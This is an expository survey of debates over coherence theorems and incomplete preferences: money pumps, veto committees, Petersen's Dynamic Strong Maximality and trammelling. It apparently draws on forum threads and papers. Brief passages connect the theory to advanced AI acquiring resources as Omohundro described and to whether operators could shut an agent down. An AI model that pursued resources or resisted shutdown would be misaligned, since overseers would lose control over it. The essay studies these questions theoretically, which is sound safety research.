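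Comparing whole plans solves the problem if the person knows about both offers. If the second offer comes as a surprise, the person can still accept it and end up with two apples and a dollar, which may be incomparable with what they would have had after making both trades, but Thornley's policy doesn't require them to. The case for calling such agents dominated therefore depends mostly on offers they don't foresee.

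Valdes (2023), in *Let's look for coherence theorems*, describes a player who passes up good bets without having any preferential gap. The player can pass and get nothing, or name a whole number. If it matches a hidden number, the player loses, and otherwise the player wins. Passing isn't dominated by naming any particular number, because that number might be the hidden one. Now let winning be worth a more than passing, losing be worth b less, and pₙ be the probability that the hidden number is n. Naming n then beats passing by

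(1 − pₙ)a − pₙb,

which is positive whenever pₙ is less than a/(a + b). There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so some number always meets this condition. Passing therefore doesn't maximize expected utility for any prior and any ordinary utilities that rank winning above passing and passing above losing.

The player has a complete ranking of the three outcomes, so this is an incoherent yet undominated strategy of roughly the kind Yudkowsky asked for. It depends on an infinite set of possibilities, which the finite version of the complete class theorem excludes. A commenter objected that someone who turns down every good bet because losing is possible gives up free money. Valdes answered that calling a bet good already assumes that odds exist, which is part of what a coherence theorem should prove. And if losing meant death and winning meant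 a cookie, a player who put survival before everything else would have good reason to turn down the bet.

In a separate exchange under the post, a commenter illustrated the worry about rocks with a human example. A woman turns down her first suitor and finds all the later ones worse, so she follows Thornley's policy, refuses them too, and ends up alone. If she can't compare being alone with any of the marriages, her choices weren't dominated. The commenter suspected that agents with fairly simple preferences in a complicated world could avoid dominated strategies only by approximately maximizing utility. Valdes doubted it, because the number game could be made arbitrarily complicated without changing its simple ranking of outcomes. Neither proved anything about the general case.

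In his answer to the 2024 question, John Wentworth noted that we can call a strategy wasteful only if we already have some quantities in mind, such as money or energy. Refusing free money is a loss for an agent that wants money. The agent in the apple and banana case does want money, but it is unclear from the woman's story whether she wanted a husband.

### Transitivity without cycles

Thornley's remark about acyclicity started a side thread on whether money pumps can establish Transitivity at all. If an agent strictly prefers A to B and B to C, it could take four attitudes to A and C, only one of which satisfies Transitivity.

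| Attitude to A and C | Transitive? | What a trader might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A to C | Yes | Nothing |
| Prefers C to A | No | Three pennies each time round the cycle |
| Indifferent | No | A dollar, in three trades |
| Preferential gap | No | Two pennies, if the agent doesn't plan ahead |

A commenter described a money pump against an agent that is indifferent between A and C. The agent starts with C, pays a dollar for B, and pays another dollar for A. A trader then offers it C and a dollar in exchange for A. The agent accepts because it gains a dollar, and it ends up with C and a dollar less than it had at the start.

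This works because adding money turns the indifference into a cycle. The agent prefers A for two dollars to B for one dollar, B for one dollar to C for free, and C for free to A for two dollars. An agent that foresaw all three offers would stop at B, so the money pump only works on an agent that is somewhat short-sighted, but Thornley accepted the point without raising this. He replied that the argument doesn't cover an agent with a preferential gap between A and C, because a small payment needn't make that agent prefer either one.

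Another commenter constructed a money pump for that agent. It first chooses between A and C, and because of the gap it will sometimes choose C. When it does, it pays a penny to trade C for B, then another to trade B for A. It ends up with A but two pennies poorer, though it could have had A for free.

Thornley answered that an agent that knows the trades in advance would predict that choosing C leads to A less two pennies, so it would reliably choose A at the start. His reasoning is slightly too quick, because an agent looking ahead from C would see that buying B leads to A less two pennies, and it may have no preference between that and keeping C. But A is still the right choice if the agent compares everything it could end up with. B less a penny is better than C, A is better than both B less a penny and A less two pennies, and no possible outcome is better than A.

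The commenter then changed the example so that choosing A at the start costs a penny. The agent still chooses A, because A less a penny also beats every outcome except C, and C loses to B less a penny. In a simpler game, where the agent chooses between A and C for free and no trades follow, it sometimes picks C. It stops picking C in the changed example, even though the only differences are that A costs a penny and choosing C brings extra options. The agent seems to be paying a penny to avoid having more options.

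Thornley called this "a cool case". He found the behaviour weird and was inclined to call it irrational, but he denied that it was dominated, because in neither game does the agent settle for something it strictly disprefers to another available option. The commenter thought that paying to avoid options was close enough to being dominated to justify keeping Transitivity. Someone else remarked that negotiators often pay to limit their own options, but they do so to change how the other side behaves. In this example the offers are fixed, and B makes C unacceptable to the agent even though the agent never chooses B.

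The two-penny pump works on an agent that doesn't know what trades are coming. Thornley made a larger concession here, saying he now doubted that advanced AI systems would know, so maybe there is reason after all to expect them to have transitive preferences. He kept the "maybe" because the philosopher Adam Bales was working on a paper with opposing considerations.

The concession does less damage to his defence of preferential gaps. An egg owner surprised by the offer to buy back her egg for a dollar can refuse without acting against any preference. The agent that has chosen C, however, strictly prefers each of the trades that follow, so it can avoid the loss only by acting against its preferences. Thornley said he still suspected there were no money pumps for Transitivity, but he mainly wanted to defend his claim about Completeness.

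### An agent with several utility functions

The commenter who wanted to keep Transitivity suggested that a weaker coherence theorem might hold without Completeness. The agent would act as if it rolled a die before each game to pick a utility function, then used that function for the whole game. It strictly prefers A to B if every function it might pick ranks A higher, and it has a gap between them if some rank A higher and others rank B higher.

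The egg owner must roll for a function only once. If she picked a new function at every step, she could trade the egg for the album under one function, then trade the album for the egg less a dollar under another. If she picks once, she never makes both trades, because no single function ranks the album at least as high as the egg and the egg less a dollar at least as high as the album. For the same reason, she never follows the one bad plan in the coin example.

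Thornley liked the conjecture and said that it roughly matched a published theorem. Economists call results of this kind *multi-utility representations*. A well-known one, by Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok, drops Completeness but keeps Transitivity, Independence and a form of Continuity. It shows that there is then a set of utility functions such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

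Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω) for every u in the set.

If the set contains only one function, this is the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem again.

The match is rough partly because the theorem describes preferences, while the conjecture describes behaviour. Suppose one utility function counts apples and another counts oranges, and the agent can have ten apples, ten oranges, or six of each. No option is better than another by both functions, so the agent may take six of each. But it would never do so if it rolled a die to choose between these two functions, because one would pick the ten apples and the other the ten oranges. To allow that choice, the die must also be able to land on weighted averages of the functions, such as the equal average, which gives six of each a score of 6 and the other two options 5.

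If the mixed basket held four of each fruit instead of six, it would not have the highest average under any weighting of apples and oranges. An agent that could toss a coin between the ten apples and the ten oranges would have no reason to choose the mixed basket, because the toss yields five of each on average. An agent that couldn't toss a coin might still choose it, and the conjecture would then fail.

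The multi-utility theorem is also a representation theorem. It assumes Transitivity and Independence, and doesn't show that an agent without them would lose anything. Another commenter proposed combining a set of utility functions with Thornley's policy, and thought the result would look like a coherence theorem "with a broader interpretation of 'expected utility'", but didn't know whether any such theorem was true.

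If the conjecture is right, preferential gaps offer less protection from the dangers Omohundro described than one might hope. Within a single game, the agent pursues one utility function as consistently as any other maximizer, and if most of the functions in its set reward acquiring resources, it will usually acquire them. If the game lasts for the agent's whole existence, the agent picks a function at random only once and pursues it throughout.

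## Whether an agent would choose to complete its own preferences

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth described an agent that has several utility functions and makes a change only if it lowers none of them. He argued that nobody can exploit such an agent and that it wastes nothing, although no single utility function fits its choices. Wentworth reversed his position in 2023, when he and David Lorell argued that incomplete preferences lead an agent to play dominated strategies, and that a capable agent would therefore commit itself to choosing as if its preferences were more complete.

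### A committee with vetoes

In Wentworth's pizza example, an agent likes pepperoni or mushroom better than plain cheese, and likes the two toppings together best. Between pepperoni alone and mushroom alone, it prefers whichever it already has. A committee of two would behave this way if one member cared only about having pepperoni, the other cared only about having mushrooms, and both had to agree to any change.

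If each member scores 1 for getting its topping and 0 otherwise, plain cheese is worth (0,0), pepperoni (1,0), mushroom (0,1) and both toppings (1,1). The committee accepts a trade if neither member's score goes down. It will swap cheese for any of the others, but it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. Wentworth pointed out that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite list of options. The smallest number of members needed is called the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is two for the pizza agent.

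Wentworth interprets "no preference" as a preference for staying put. Thornley's egg owner is free to keep the egg or take the album, but a veto committee in her position would always keep the egg. People often behave like the committee, for example by sticking with the status quo and valuing things more once they own them. *Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, uses a theory of rational choice with incomplete preferences to help explain such habits.

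Wentworth was most interested in the case of a financial market. A market is very hard to exploit, yet in general it has no utility function, because what it buys and sells depends on how wealth is spread among the traders. Two markets with the same prices can end up holding different portfolios if different traders got rich in each. The traders will never spontaneously vote to redistribute their wealth, so the market stays with whatever distribution it has. Wentworth thought that competition and evolution select for systems that don't lose resources, but he saw no particular reason why they would select against this kind of dependence on history.

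### Why the members would strike a bargain

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about the market. Suppose it has two traders, Alice and Bob, who are offered two deals. In one, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first deal and Bob vetoes the second. But if they accepted both, Alice would gain two peppers overall and Bob would have as many mushrooms as before. Alice could then give Bob a pepper, leaving each with one more than they started with. Soares expected competent traders to find a way to do this.

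Wentworth objected that there is no neutral way to divide the gains, because utility functions have no common scale and so nobody can just add Alice's utility to Bob's and maximize the total. Soares granted that the traders need something more, such as a shared idea of what is fair, but thought this a small requirement for intelligent agents that want resources. He also granted that many existing systems are better at avoiding money pumps than at taking sure gains. Wentworth's example was the pancreas and the thalamus, which will not start trading energy with each other.

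The argument also works without side payments. Soares imagined Alice and Bob facing one of two offers, each with a 50% chance. Either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or Bob gains $1,000,000 and Alice loses $1. If they wait to see which offer comes, whoever would lose $1 will veto it, but if they agree beforehand to accept either one, each can expect to gain almost $500,000.

Applying the committee argument to a single agent requires assuming that the agent would do by itself what the members would do by negotiating. Wentworth stated this assumption in a comment on Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), which was written partly to refute him and Lorell. He wrote that if the members would trade with one another to imitate more complete preferences, a single agent with the same incomplete preferences would commit in advance to act the same way, but he added that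 he had "never worked through the math on that."

In Soares's example, a trustee looks after Alice's and Bob's money. The trustee wants each of them to be richer, values uncertain sums at their expected amount, and has no view on how to weigh a gain for one against a loss for the other. Before the offer arrives, the trustee has four possible plans.

| If Alice would gain the million | If Bob would gain the million | Alice's expected gain | Bob's expected gain | Is there a plan the trustee prefers? |
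|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | $0 | $0 | Yes, accepting both |
| Accept | Refuse | $500,000 | −$0.50 | No |
| Refuse | Accept | −$0.50 | $500,000 | No |
| Accept | Accept | $499,999.50 | $499,999.50 | No |

A trustee who lets either client's interests veto each offer as it comes will refuse both, which is the only bad plan, so the trustee would commit in advance to accepting both. An observer would then see the trustee give up a dollar of Bob's money for a million of Alice's, or the reverse, as though the two clients' dollars had an exchange rate somewhere between one to a million and a million to one. If each offer instead gained one client two dollars and lost the other one dollar, accepting both would still beat refusing both, and the implied rate would have to lie between one to two and two to one. An agent that expects many offers on close terms would therefore commit itself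 to something close to a definite rate. This is the best argument that agents would complete their own preferences.

### A gain that vetoes miss

The same problem arises without any uncertainty in the two swaps that take the egg owner from the egg (A) to the album (B) and then to the egg plus a dollar (A+). Gustafsson and others call this a *single-sweetening money pump*, although she risks only missing out on a free dollar.

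On the committee model, she has one member who cares about the egg and another who cares about the album, and both like money. The first member vetoes the first swap because it gives up the egg. So she keeps A, although two swaps would have brought her A+, which both members prefer. The second member could solve the problem by promising to agree to the second swap, but the promise has to be binding, because once she has the album, that member would rather keep it.

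A single agent that compares whole plans gets the dollar without forming a preference between eggs and albums. The sweetening sequence therefore supports planning ahead, which is a weaker conclusion than Wentworth and Lorell drew.

### Petersen's choice rule

Petersen set out to show that an agent can get all such gains and keep the gaps in its preferences. He separates two standards. An agent is *unexploitable* if no money pump can force it into a sure loss. It is *opportunistic* if its preferences and choice rule never permit it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. Wentworth's veto committee meets the first standard but not the second. Any opportunistic agent is also unexploitable, and so is what Petersen calls *invulnerable*.

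His rule builds on one from Bradley's (2015) *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The usual rule for agents with incomplete preferences, Maximality, permits any option unless the agent strictly prefers another available one. Bradley's *Strong Maximality* is stricter. The agent first eliminates every option that it likes less than another, then repeatedly eliminates any remaining option that is tied with an eliminated one, until no such options remain.

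Bradley's example is a teacher with rough marks for three students.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping marks as equal. Ann ranks above Bob, because she is clearly better at maths and their English marks overlap. Bob and Carol tie, since each is clearly better at one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked. If there is one prize, Maximality allows the teacher to give it to Ann or Carol. Strong Maximality allows only Ann, because Carol is tied with Bob, who is ruled out.

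The teacher's ranking isn't transitive, but Bradley thinks that is acceptable because he requires only *Suzumura consistency*, which forbids any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one. He proves that Strong Maximality always permits at least one option from a finite set if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, with a gap between A and C, is also Suzumura consistent, so Petersen's main results cover one of the intransitive agents that were a problem for Thornley in his thread. If the preferences are transitive, as the egg owner's are, Strong Maximality and plain Maximality permit the same choices.

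Neither rule is enough when choices come in sequence, because both permit the last step of the single-souring pump, in which the owner trades the album for the egg less a dollar. Petersen therefore adds a condition that looks back. Under *Dynamic Strong Maximality* (DSM), a plan is permissible at some point in the tree if

- (a) it is strongly maximal among the plans still available, and
- (b) no other plan that passes the first test was more choiceworthy earlier.

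At the start, the owner could end up with the egg, the album, or the egg less a dollar. The last is worse than the egg, so only the egg and the album are acceptable. When she later has the album, both her remaining options pass test (a). But of the two, only the album was acceptable at the start, so (b) requires her to keep it.

For the comparison in (b), Petersen's results require that one plan was acceptable earlier and the other wasn't. The article's summary describes the rejected plans as ones that another acceptable plan "previously strictly dominated". If that meant she strictly preferred the album to the egg less a dollar, the rule would fail here, because she has no such preference.

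Condition (b) only chooses among plans that have passed (a), so DSM never requires an agent to act against its current preferences. This resolves the problem of the lost gamble that made Thornley revise his policy, since the agent is free to take the $9. DSM also protects the owner in Gustafsson's four-offer pump. Of the game's five possible endings, only the egg and the album at no cost are acceptable at the outset, so she never pays the trader to go away.

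In the sweetening sequence, the owner can end up with A (the egg), B (the album) or A+ (the egg and the dollar). She rules out A because A+ is better. She has no preference between B and A+, so either is acceptable. She must therefore accept the first swap, after which she may keep B or swap it for A+.

| Rule | First swap | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Veto each trade separately | Refuse | A |
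| Thornley's policy, read literally | Accept or refuse | A, B or A+ |
| DSM | Accept | B or A+ |

A critic in the comments objected to the middle column, pointing out that the owner has no preference between A and B, yet the prospect of A+ forces her to give up A for B. That is true of her first move, but she can still end up with either B or A+. Petersen replied that neither had become compulsory.

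### What the propositions establish

How well an agent does also depends on how it plans, and decision theorists disagree about the right way to plan. Petersen therefore gives separate results for three kinds of planner.

A *naive* chooser looks ahead at each step, picks an acceptable plan and starts on it, without asking whether it will still want to follow the plan later. It may switch to another acceptable plan partway through. A *sophisticated* chooser uses backward induction and considers only plans it expects to carry out. A *resolute* chooser sticks to the plan it made at the start, even if it later prefers another.

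| Planner | When outcomes are certain | When some are uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, with Strong Maximality | Nobody can force it into a loss, but it may drift into one | No result given |
| Naive, with DSM | Invulnerable | Invulnerable if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it |
| Sophisticated, with Strong Maximality | Not always opportunistic | Not always opportunistic |
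| Sophisticated, with DSM | Invulnerable | Invulnerable, even if such chances do depend on its plans |
| Resolute | Invulnerable by construction | Invulnerable by construction |

The result for naive choosers rests on a form of consistency over time. A plan that is acceptable now remains acceptable at every later point on its path, and anything the agent finds acceptable later was acceptable at the start. A naive agent can therefore keep changing its mind without reaching a result that it would have rejected at the start. If chance is involved, a plan must specify what the agent will do in each contingency, and the agent compares whole plans by their expected value on every utility function in its set. In the trustee's case, before either offer arrived, the agent would rule out refusing both. It could still have bad luck afterwards, as could any agent that takes a gamble.

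Backward induction is harder for an agent with gaps in its preferences, because it can't predict its own choice when it has no preference between the options. Petersen borrows a procedure from Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which the agent splits the problem into one version for each choice it might make at such a point, solves each version, and picks the best solution. This isn't enough with Strong Maximality alone, because backward induction compares only the options that remain at each point, and adding an earlier option can change which of them are acceptable. For example, the album and the egg less a dollar are both acceptable when they are the only options, but adding the egg rules out the egg less a dollar and leaves the album acceptable. DSM fixes this by including the earlier comparison in the later choice.

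The result for sophisticated agents under uncertainty is the most general of the set. It covers puzzles in which a predictor chooses what to show an agent by forecasting how the agent will respond. Petersen assumes throughout that the agent's preferences stay the same, its beliefs are precise probabilities, and the decision tree is finite.

Little needs proving for resolute choosers, and Petersen omits the derivations. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) had likewise observed that agents who depart from expected utility in other ways can always get an undominated strategy by sticking to the plan they judged best at the beginning. But their later choices then depend on parts of the tree they can no longer reach. The same is true of choices under DSM, so anyone who accepts the separability principle behind Gustafsson's pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* can grant all of Petersen's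 theorems and still call the agent irrational.

Petersen has continued this work in "Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom", which Petersen's CV lists as forthcoming in the journal *Theory and Decision*. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, Petersen looks for the most permissive rule of this sort for agents whose preferences are incomplete but transitive.

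### What remains of the case for completion

When a reader asked where Wentworth and Lorell's argument goes wrong, Petersen answered that they had tacitly assumed a particular way of planning and a particular way of choosing. The agent looks only one step ahead, and if that step leads to a further choice, it treats that choice as some default result. When it chooses, it also favors a default, which it leaves only for something it strictly prefers. An agent built this way does pass up sure gains, but because of how it plans and chooses rather than because of its preferences.

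Of the two assumptions, short-sightedness causes the problem. If the egg owner keeps her default but judges whole plans against it, she will make both swaps in the sweetening sequence, because she prefers A+ to the egg she would otherwise keep. If she drops the default but stays short-sighted, she may still refuse the first swap and miss the dollar, and she also becomes vulnerable to the single-souring pump. The critic who objected to the forced first move arrived at a version of the far-sighted rule in which an agent uses its starting point to break ties. Under that rule, an owner who starts with A ends with A+, and one who starts with B keeps B.

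Petersen also asked Wentworth for an example of a commitment that an agent would strictly prefer to what it would have done under DSM. No such commitment exists in the settings his propositions cover, because DSM already excludes any plan that the agent likes less than another. The trustee's commitment is better than refusing both offers, but a trustee who follows DSM would not have refused both anyway. So the bargaining argument shows that a veto committee has a reason to change, but it can change its rule for making choices without changing its preferences.

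Another commenter thought this missed the point. In their view, nobody can improve on a DSM agent because it already does what the members of the bargaining committee would do. The trustee's table partly supports this. Each of the three plans that DSM permits fits some exchange rate between Alice's money and Bob's, and the one it forbids fits none. But DSM doesn't select a rate, so the trustee may favour Alice in this problem and Bob in a separate one next year. The far-sighted trustee with a default is more constrained, because accepting both offers is the only plan that beats the default of refusing both. Wentworth was unpersuaded and raised a different worry, known as trammelling, that a DSM agent would still behave more and more as if its preferences were complete.

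The propositions also assume that the agent has some idea of what it will be offered later. Petersen considers an owner who thinks that the first swap leads only to the album. She may reasonably keep the egg, and then learn that she could have had the egg and a dollar. He blames her ignorance, and points out that an owner who was indifferent between egg and album could make the same mistake. He is right about this example, and an owner who strictly preferred the egg would make the mistake every time. But his explanation doesn't cover the case from Thornley's thread in which an agent that can't foresee its second choice sometimes stays a dollar short only because of its gap.

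Wentworth had a more general doubt about examples like these. He suspected that small decision trees implicitly exclude most possible trades, and he expected the counterexamples to matter less in a larger world with more opportunities to trade. Petersen replied that his results hold for trees of any size. This is true, but the work of applying the rule grows quickly. If the trustee might face any one of thirty offers, each of which can be accepted or refused, there are 2³⁰ plans to compare, or just over a billion. A much quicker way to find an acceptable plan is to choose an exchange rate between Alice's money and Bob's at the start and apply it to whatever offer arrives. This gains no extra money for either client, and the trustee can choose another rate for the next problem, but within this problem the trustee acts exactly like an agent with complete preferences.

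## Whether repeated choices make preferences complete in practice

An agent that follows Thornley's policy avoids ending up worse off by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Charlie Steiner, commenting on *There are no coherence theorems*, thought this conceded more than it seemed to. The agent has incomplete preferences and a memory, but to an observer it seems to value equally whichever options it first happened to choose between. Once it has encountered most of the options it might later be offered, its preferences will look complete.

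One reply pointed out that the single-souring pump reveals little about the owner's preferences. If she always refuses the first swap, an observer learns only that she doesn't strictly prefer what would follow. If she always accepts it and then keeps the album, the observer learns only that she doesn't strictly prefer the egg less a dollar to the album. Neither habit shows what she would choose if offered only those two options, so neither shows that she values them equally. But the reply covers only two choices, and Steiner was worried about a long run of them.

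### Preferences as behaviour

Lucius Bushnaq took Steiner's point further. He argued that decision theory treats an agent as a black box, so it doesn't matter whether the agent settled all its wants in advance or works them out one choice at a time. In his view, if the agent's behaviour fits a utility function, it has complete preferences: "If it quacks like a duck, it's a duck." The complete class theorem would then apply to Thornley's agent after all.

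Thornley answered with the example of an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If its preferences are about flavours, it is wasting money, and the coherence argument predicts that it will stop. If its preferences are about sequences of trades, it may be getting the sequence it likes best, and the argument predicts no change. The argument was meant to predict behaviour, but because the trades look the same in both cases, it can't do so until we specify what the preferences are about. Once we do, we can detect violations of Completeness just by watching the agent.

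This answers Bushnaq's general principle. Grace had made a related point with her gym example. Steiner's worry remains, though. Even if we settle that the preferences are about eggs, albums and dollars, an agent with a long memory might end up choosing among them as a utility maximizer would.

Another commenter couldn't see how adopting a policy of always choosing the album over the egg minus a dollar differed from coming to prefer the album. Thornley replied that it depends on the definition of "prefer". If preferring X to Y just means reliably choosing X, there is no difference. But one could also require the agent to take every opportunity to shift probability from Y to X, and an owner who is only honouring a past refusal needn't do that. He also thought it mattered a good deal whether money pumps push an agent to fill all the gaps in its preferences in advance, or only particular gaps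 after particular offers.

An agent that doesn't bother to shift probability seems to be open to a money pump made of lotteries, a possibility someone asked about in the thread. Suppose the owner gives up the egg and then has to choose between two lotteries. The first has a 90% chance of the album and a 10% chance of the egg less a dollar, and the second has the chances reversed. If her gap is so wide that the album might be worth ten dollars more than the egg, the second lottery isn't strictly worse than the egg, and Thornley's policy lets her take it. She could have done better by randomizing at the start, keeping the egg with probability 8/9 and otherwise giving it up and taking the first lottery. That gives her the same 10% chance of the album, but only about a 1% chance of losing the dollar instead of 90%. To avoid such losses, an agent has to attend to probabilities, which brings its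 policy closer to a preference even on Thornley's stricter definition.

### What a record of refusals does

Thornley conceded part of Steiner's point when a reader asked whether his agent satisfies Completeness whenever it faces a decision for the second time. After only one decision, choosing A over B, the agent must later choose A over B-, but it may still choose either option between A and B+, or between A- and B. Once it has made "a sufficiently wide variety of past decisions", it must act as if its preferences were complete. Thornley added that the agent might take a very long time to reach that point, or never reach it.

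Suppose, for example, that every egg and every album comes with a whole-dollar amount from $0 to $10, and that the owner has a preferential gap between any egg and any album. At different times she has turned down an egg with $6 and an album with $4. The policy now forbids her from choosing any egg with less than $6 or any album with less than $4.

| Offer | What the policy allows |
|---|---|
| Egg with $8 or album with $5 | Either |
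| Egg with $8 or album with $2 | Only the egg |
| Egg with $3 or album with $5 | Only the album |
| Egg with $3 or album with $2 | Neither |

She can face the last offer only if she didn't foresee it, and she then has to break the policy. Turning down a better egg or album raises one of the two thresholds. Once she has turned down an egg with $10 and an album with $10 on separate occasions, she can choose freely only between those two. She then chooses as someone would if they thought those two equally good and everything else worse.

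How soon her preferences become complete in practice depends on the quality of the offers she turns down and on which version of the policy she follows. Thornley had restricted the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the refusal, which in ordinary life would exclude most of her past refusals.

People may complete their preferences in another way. A commenter mentioned choice-supportive bias, the tendency to think better of an option after choosing it, and suggested that such habits probably make people more coherent over time. An AI system that learned such a habit would change its preferences as well as its policy, and Thornley's argument does not rule this out.

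### Petersen's account of trammelling

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* examines whether an agent that follows DSM, Petersen's rule for choosing among acceptable plans, would eventually behave like one with complete preferences. Petersen calls this worry "trammelling", which he defines as an agent's earlier choices shrinking the set of options it may permissibly choose. The definition relies on Bradley's distinction between the choices that an agent's preferences permit, those they make mandatory, and the one the agent actually makes.

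Petersen and Eric Chen wrote the part about agents that know their decision tree. They imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up. It picked arbitrarily and is now carrying out its pick, though if it walks towards the hay, it may look as if it prefers hay.

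Petersen and Chen face a harder case, which has the same structure as the following choice. The egg owner can take the egg plus a dollar now, or go on to a choice between the plain egg and the album. If she goes on, she will certainly take the album, even though she has a preferential gap between it and the plain egg. Petersen and Chen deny that this is trammelling. They argue that the plain egg was never acceptable, because the egg plus a dollar is better, so she was really choosing between the egg plus a dollar and the album, and was free to take either. They say the same about uncertain futures, because a plan specifies what to do in every contingency, and any restrictions therefore already apply to the plans she can choose from at the outset.

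An agent may also meet possibilities that it had never considered. Petersen treats these cases separately, and the support for his conclusions varies.

| Agent's situation | Do its permitted options shrink? | Support |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the tree, or has probabilities for how it may unfold | No | A conceptual argument |
| The tree grows unexpectedly but brings no new outcomes | No | A proof, for trees without chance events |
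| The tree grows unexpectedly and brings new outcomes | Sometimes, within a bound | A proof, for trees without chance events and with further assumptions about comparisons |
| The tree grows unexpectedly and contains chance events | Petersen expects similar results | None yet |

In the second row, which is the simplest case, the owner takes the egg over the album and then discovers that she can still swap. Both options were acceptable before, and both are still acceptable because there is nothing new to compare them with.

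New outcomes are different because they can make an earlier choice restrict a later one. Suppose the owner swaps the egg for the album and expects no more offers. The trader then offers her the egg less a dollar. To be sure of avoiding a loss, she has to remember that she had the egg and keep the album. If the album and the egg less a dollar had been her only options from the start, she could have taken either. Petersen accepts that this is a form of trammelling.

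For these cases he extends DSM by joining the new tree to the old one and comparing options across both. The agent then rejects anything worse than what it knows it could have had. It ignores possible surprises on branches it didn't take.

He also has to require transitive preferences here, which his earlier results didn't. Suppose an agent prefers A to C and C to B but has a gap between A and B. It might take B, and only then discover that it can trade B for C. Whether or not it trades, it ends up with an option worse than another in the combined tree. An agent with transitive preferences would prefer A to B, so it would never have taken B.

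### How much the bound guarantees

Petersen's bound depends on sorting options into *comparability classes*. The agent can compare any two options in the same class, but no two from different classes. He proves that, whatever surprises arrive, the agent is guaranteed to remain free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes. The proof takes the best option from each class. No option beats these, so nothing in the agent's past can rule them out. Petersen concludes that full completion won't occur, and that the question is "whether preferential gaps will disappear in a way that matters".

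The theorem guarantees less than this suggests. If eggs and albums each come with a whole-dollar amount from $0 to $10, there are eleven options of each kind and 121 ways to pair an egg with an album. The theorem's guarantee covers only one of these pairs, the egg with $10 and the album with $10. This is also the pair left after a long record of refusals under Thornley's policy.

An agent that was indifferent between the two best options would also be free to choose either. An observer can tell a gap from a tie only by offering a slightly better version of one of the options, and neither class contains one. So the theorem allows for an agent whose behaviour can no longer be distinguished from that of an agent with complete preferences and a tie at the top. Gaps may well survive among the other 120 pairs too, depending on which surprises arrive and in what order.

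The bound also assumes that comparability is transitive, meaning that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. Many natural examples of gaps break this assumption. If the egg owner would prefer the album plus a million dollars to the egg, she can compare that package with the egg and with the album alone, but she still can't compare the egg with the album. Lederman's consumer can compare a basket of five apples and five oranges with the same basket plus an apple, and with the same basket plus an orange, but can't compare the two larger baskets with each other.

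Petersen illustrates the bound with options that are pairs ⟨s, c⟩. The agent can compare two options only if they have the same s, and then it prefers the one with more c. The theorem suits agents like this, which can't compare options with different s no matter how much c either option has.

### Two menus and a sequence

A reader asked Petersen for a case in which an agent with incomplete preferences can't be represented as having complete ones. He replied by comparing two menus. The agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has a preferential gap between either version of A and either version of B.

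| Menu | What the agent may choose | What it would choose if it were indifferent between A+ and B |
|---|---|---|
| A+, A, B | A+ or B | A+ or B |
| A+, B, B+ | A+ or B+ | Only B+ |

Indifference between A+ and B is the only complete ranking that fits the first menu perfectly, but it gives the wrong prediction for the second. B+ is better than B, so an agent indifferent between A+ and B would have to prefer B+ to A+.

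An observer might need only two choices to rule out a complete and transitive ranking with B+ above B. Suppose the agent takes B from the first menu and A+ from the second. Under such a ranking, the first choice would mean that B is at least as good as A+, and the second that A+ is at least as good as B+. B would then be at least as good as B+, which contradicts the ranking. This reasoning works only if the two menus are separate problems, and the reader wondered whether they were.

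Petersen then gave a sequential version in which the agent picks one item from {A, B+}, then one from {A+, B}, and keeps both. It won't end up with A and B, because A+ and B+ together are better. The other three combinations are permissible.

| What the agent ends up with | A complete ranking that fits |
|---|---|
| A and A+ | Every A above every B |
| B+ and A+ | A+ and B+ above A and B |
| B+ and B | Every B above every A |
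| A and B | None |

If we modelled this agent as indifferent between A and B+, we would wrongly rule out its ending up with both B+ and B. So Petersen can say that incomplete preferences predict its behaviour better. But each result he permits also fits some complete ranking. Petersen had remarked that anyone can rationalize a decision afterwards, and that the hard part is prediction. The reader granted this but was thinking about how to design agents that behave more safely. If complete preferences could have produced the same behaviour, the reader argued, we might as well build the agent with them.

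### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth raised a similar objection a couple of months after the article appeared. As he understood DSM, the agent somehow picks one of the permissible plans at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen's argument about known trees seemed to him to be that this isn't trammelling because nobody can tell in advance which plan the agent will pick. Wentworth objected that one could equally say that an agent's preferences become complete over time, but that this doesn't count because nobody knows which complete preferences it will end up with. In his view, DSM "frontloads all the trammelling". He was interested in whether operators could shut an agent down, so he cared about what the agent does, not what its rule would have permitted.

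Petersen replied that the set of permissible options hasn't shrunk, so there is no trammelling to move to the start. An agent that takes B from {A, A+, B} might take A+ if it faced the same menu again, so we can't infer that it prefers B. Permissibility mattered to him because he hoped to use it in Thornley's shutdown proposal, which needs an agent that doesn't mind probability moving between particular outcomes. He argued that if A, B and C are all permissible, the agent won't care whether it gets A for sure, an even chance of A or B, or an equal chance of all three.

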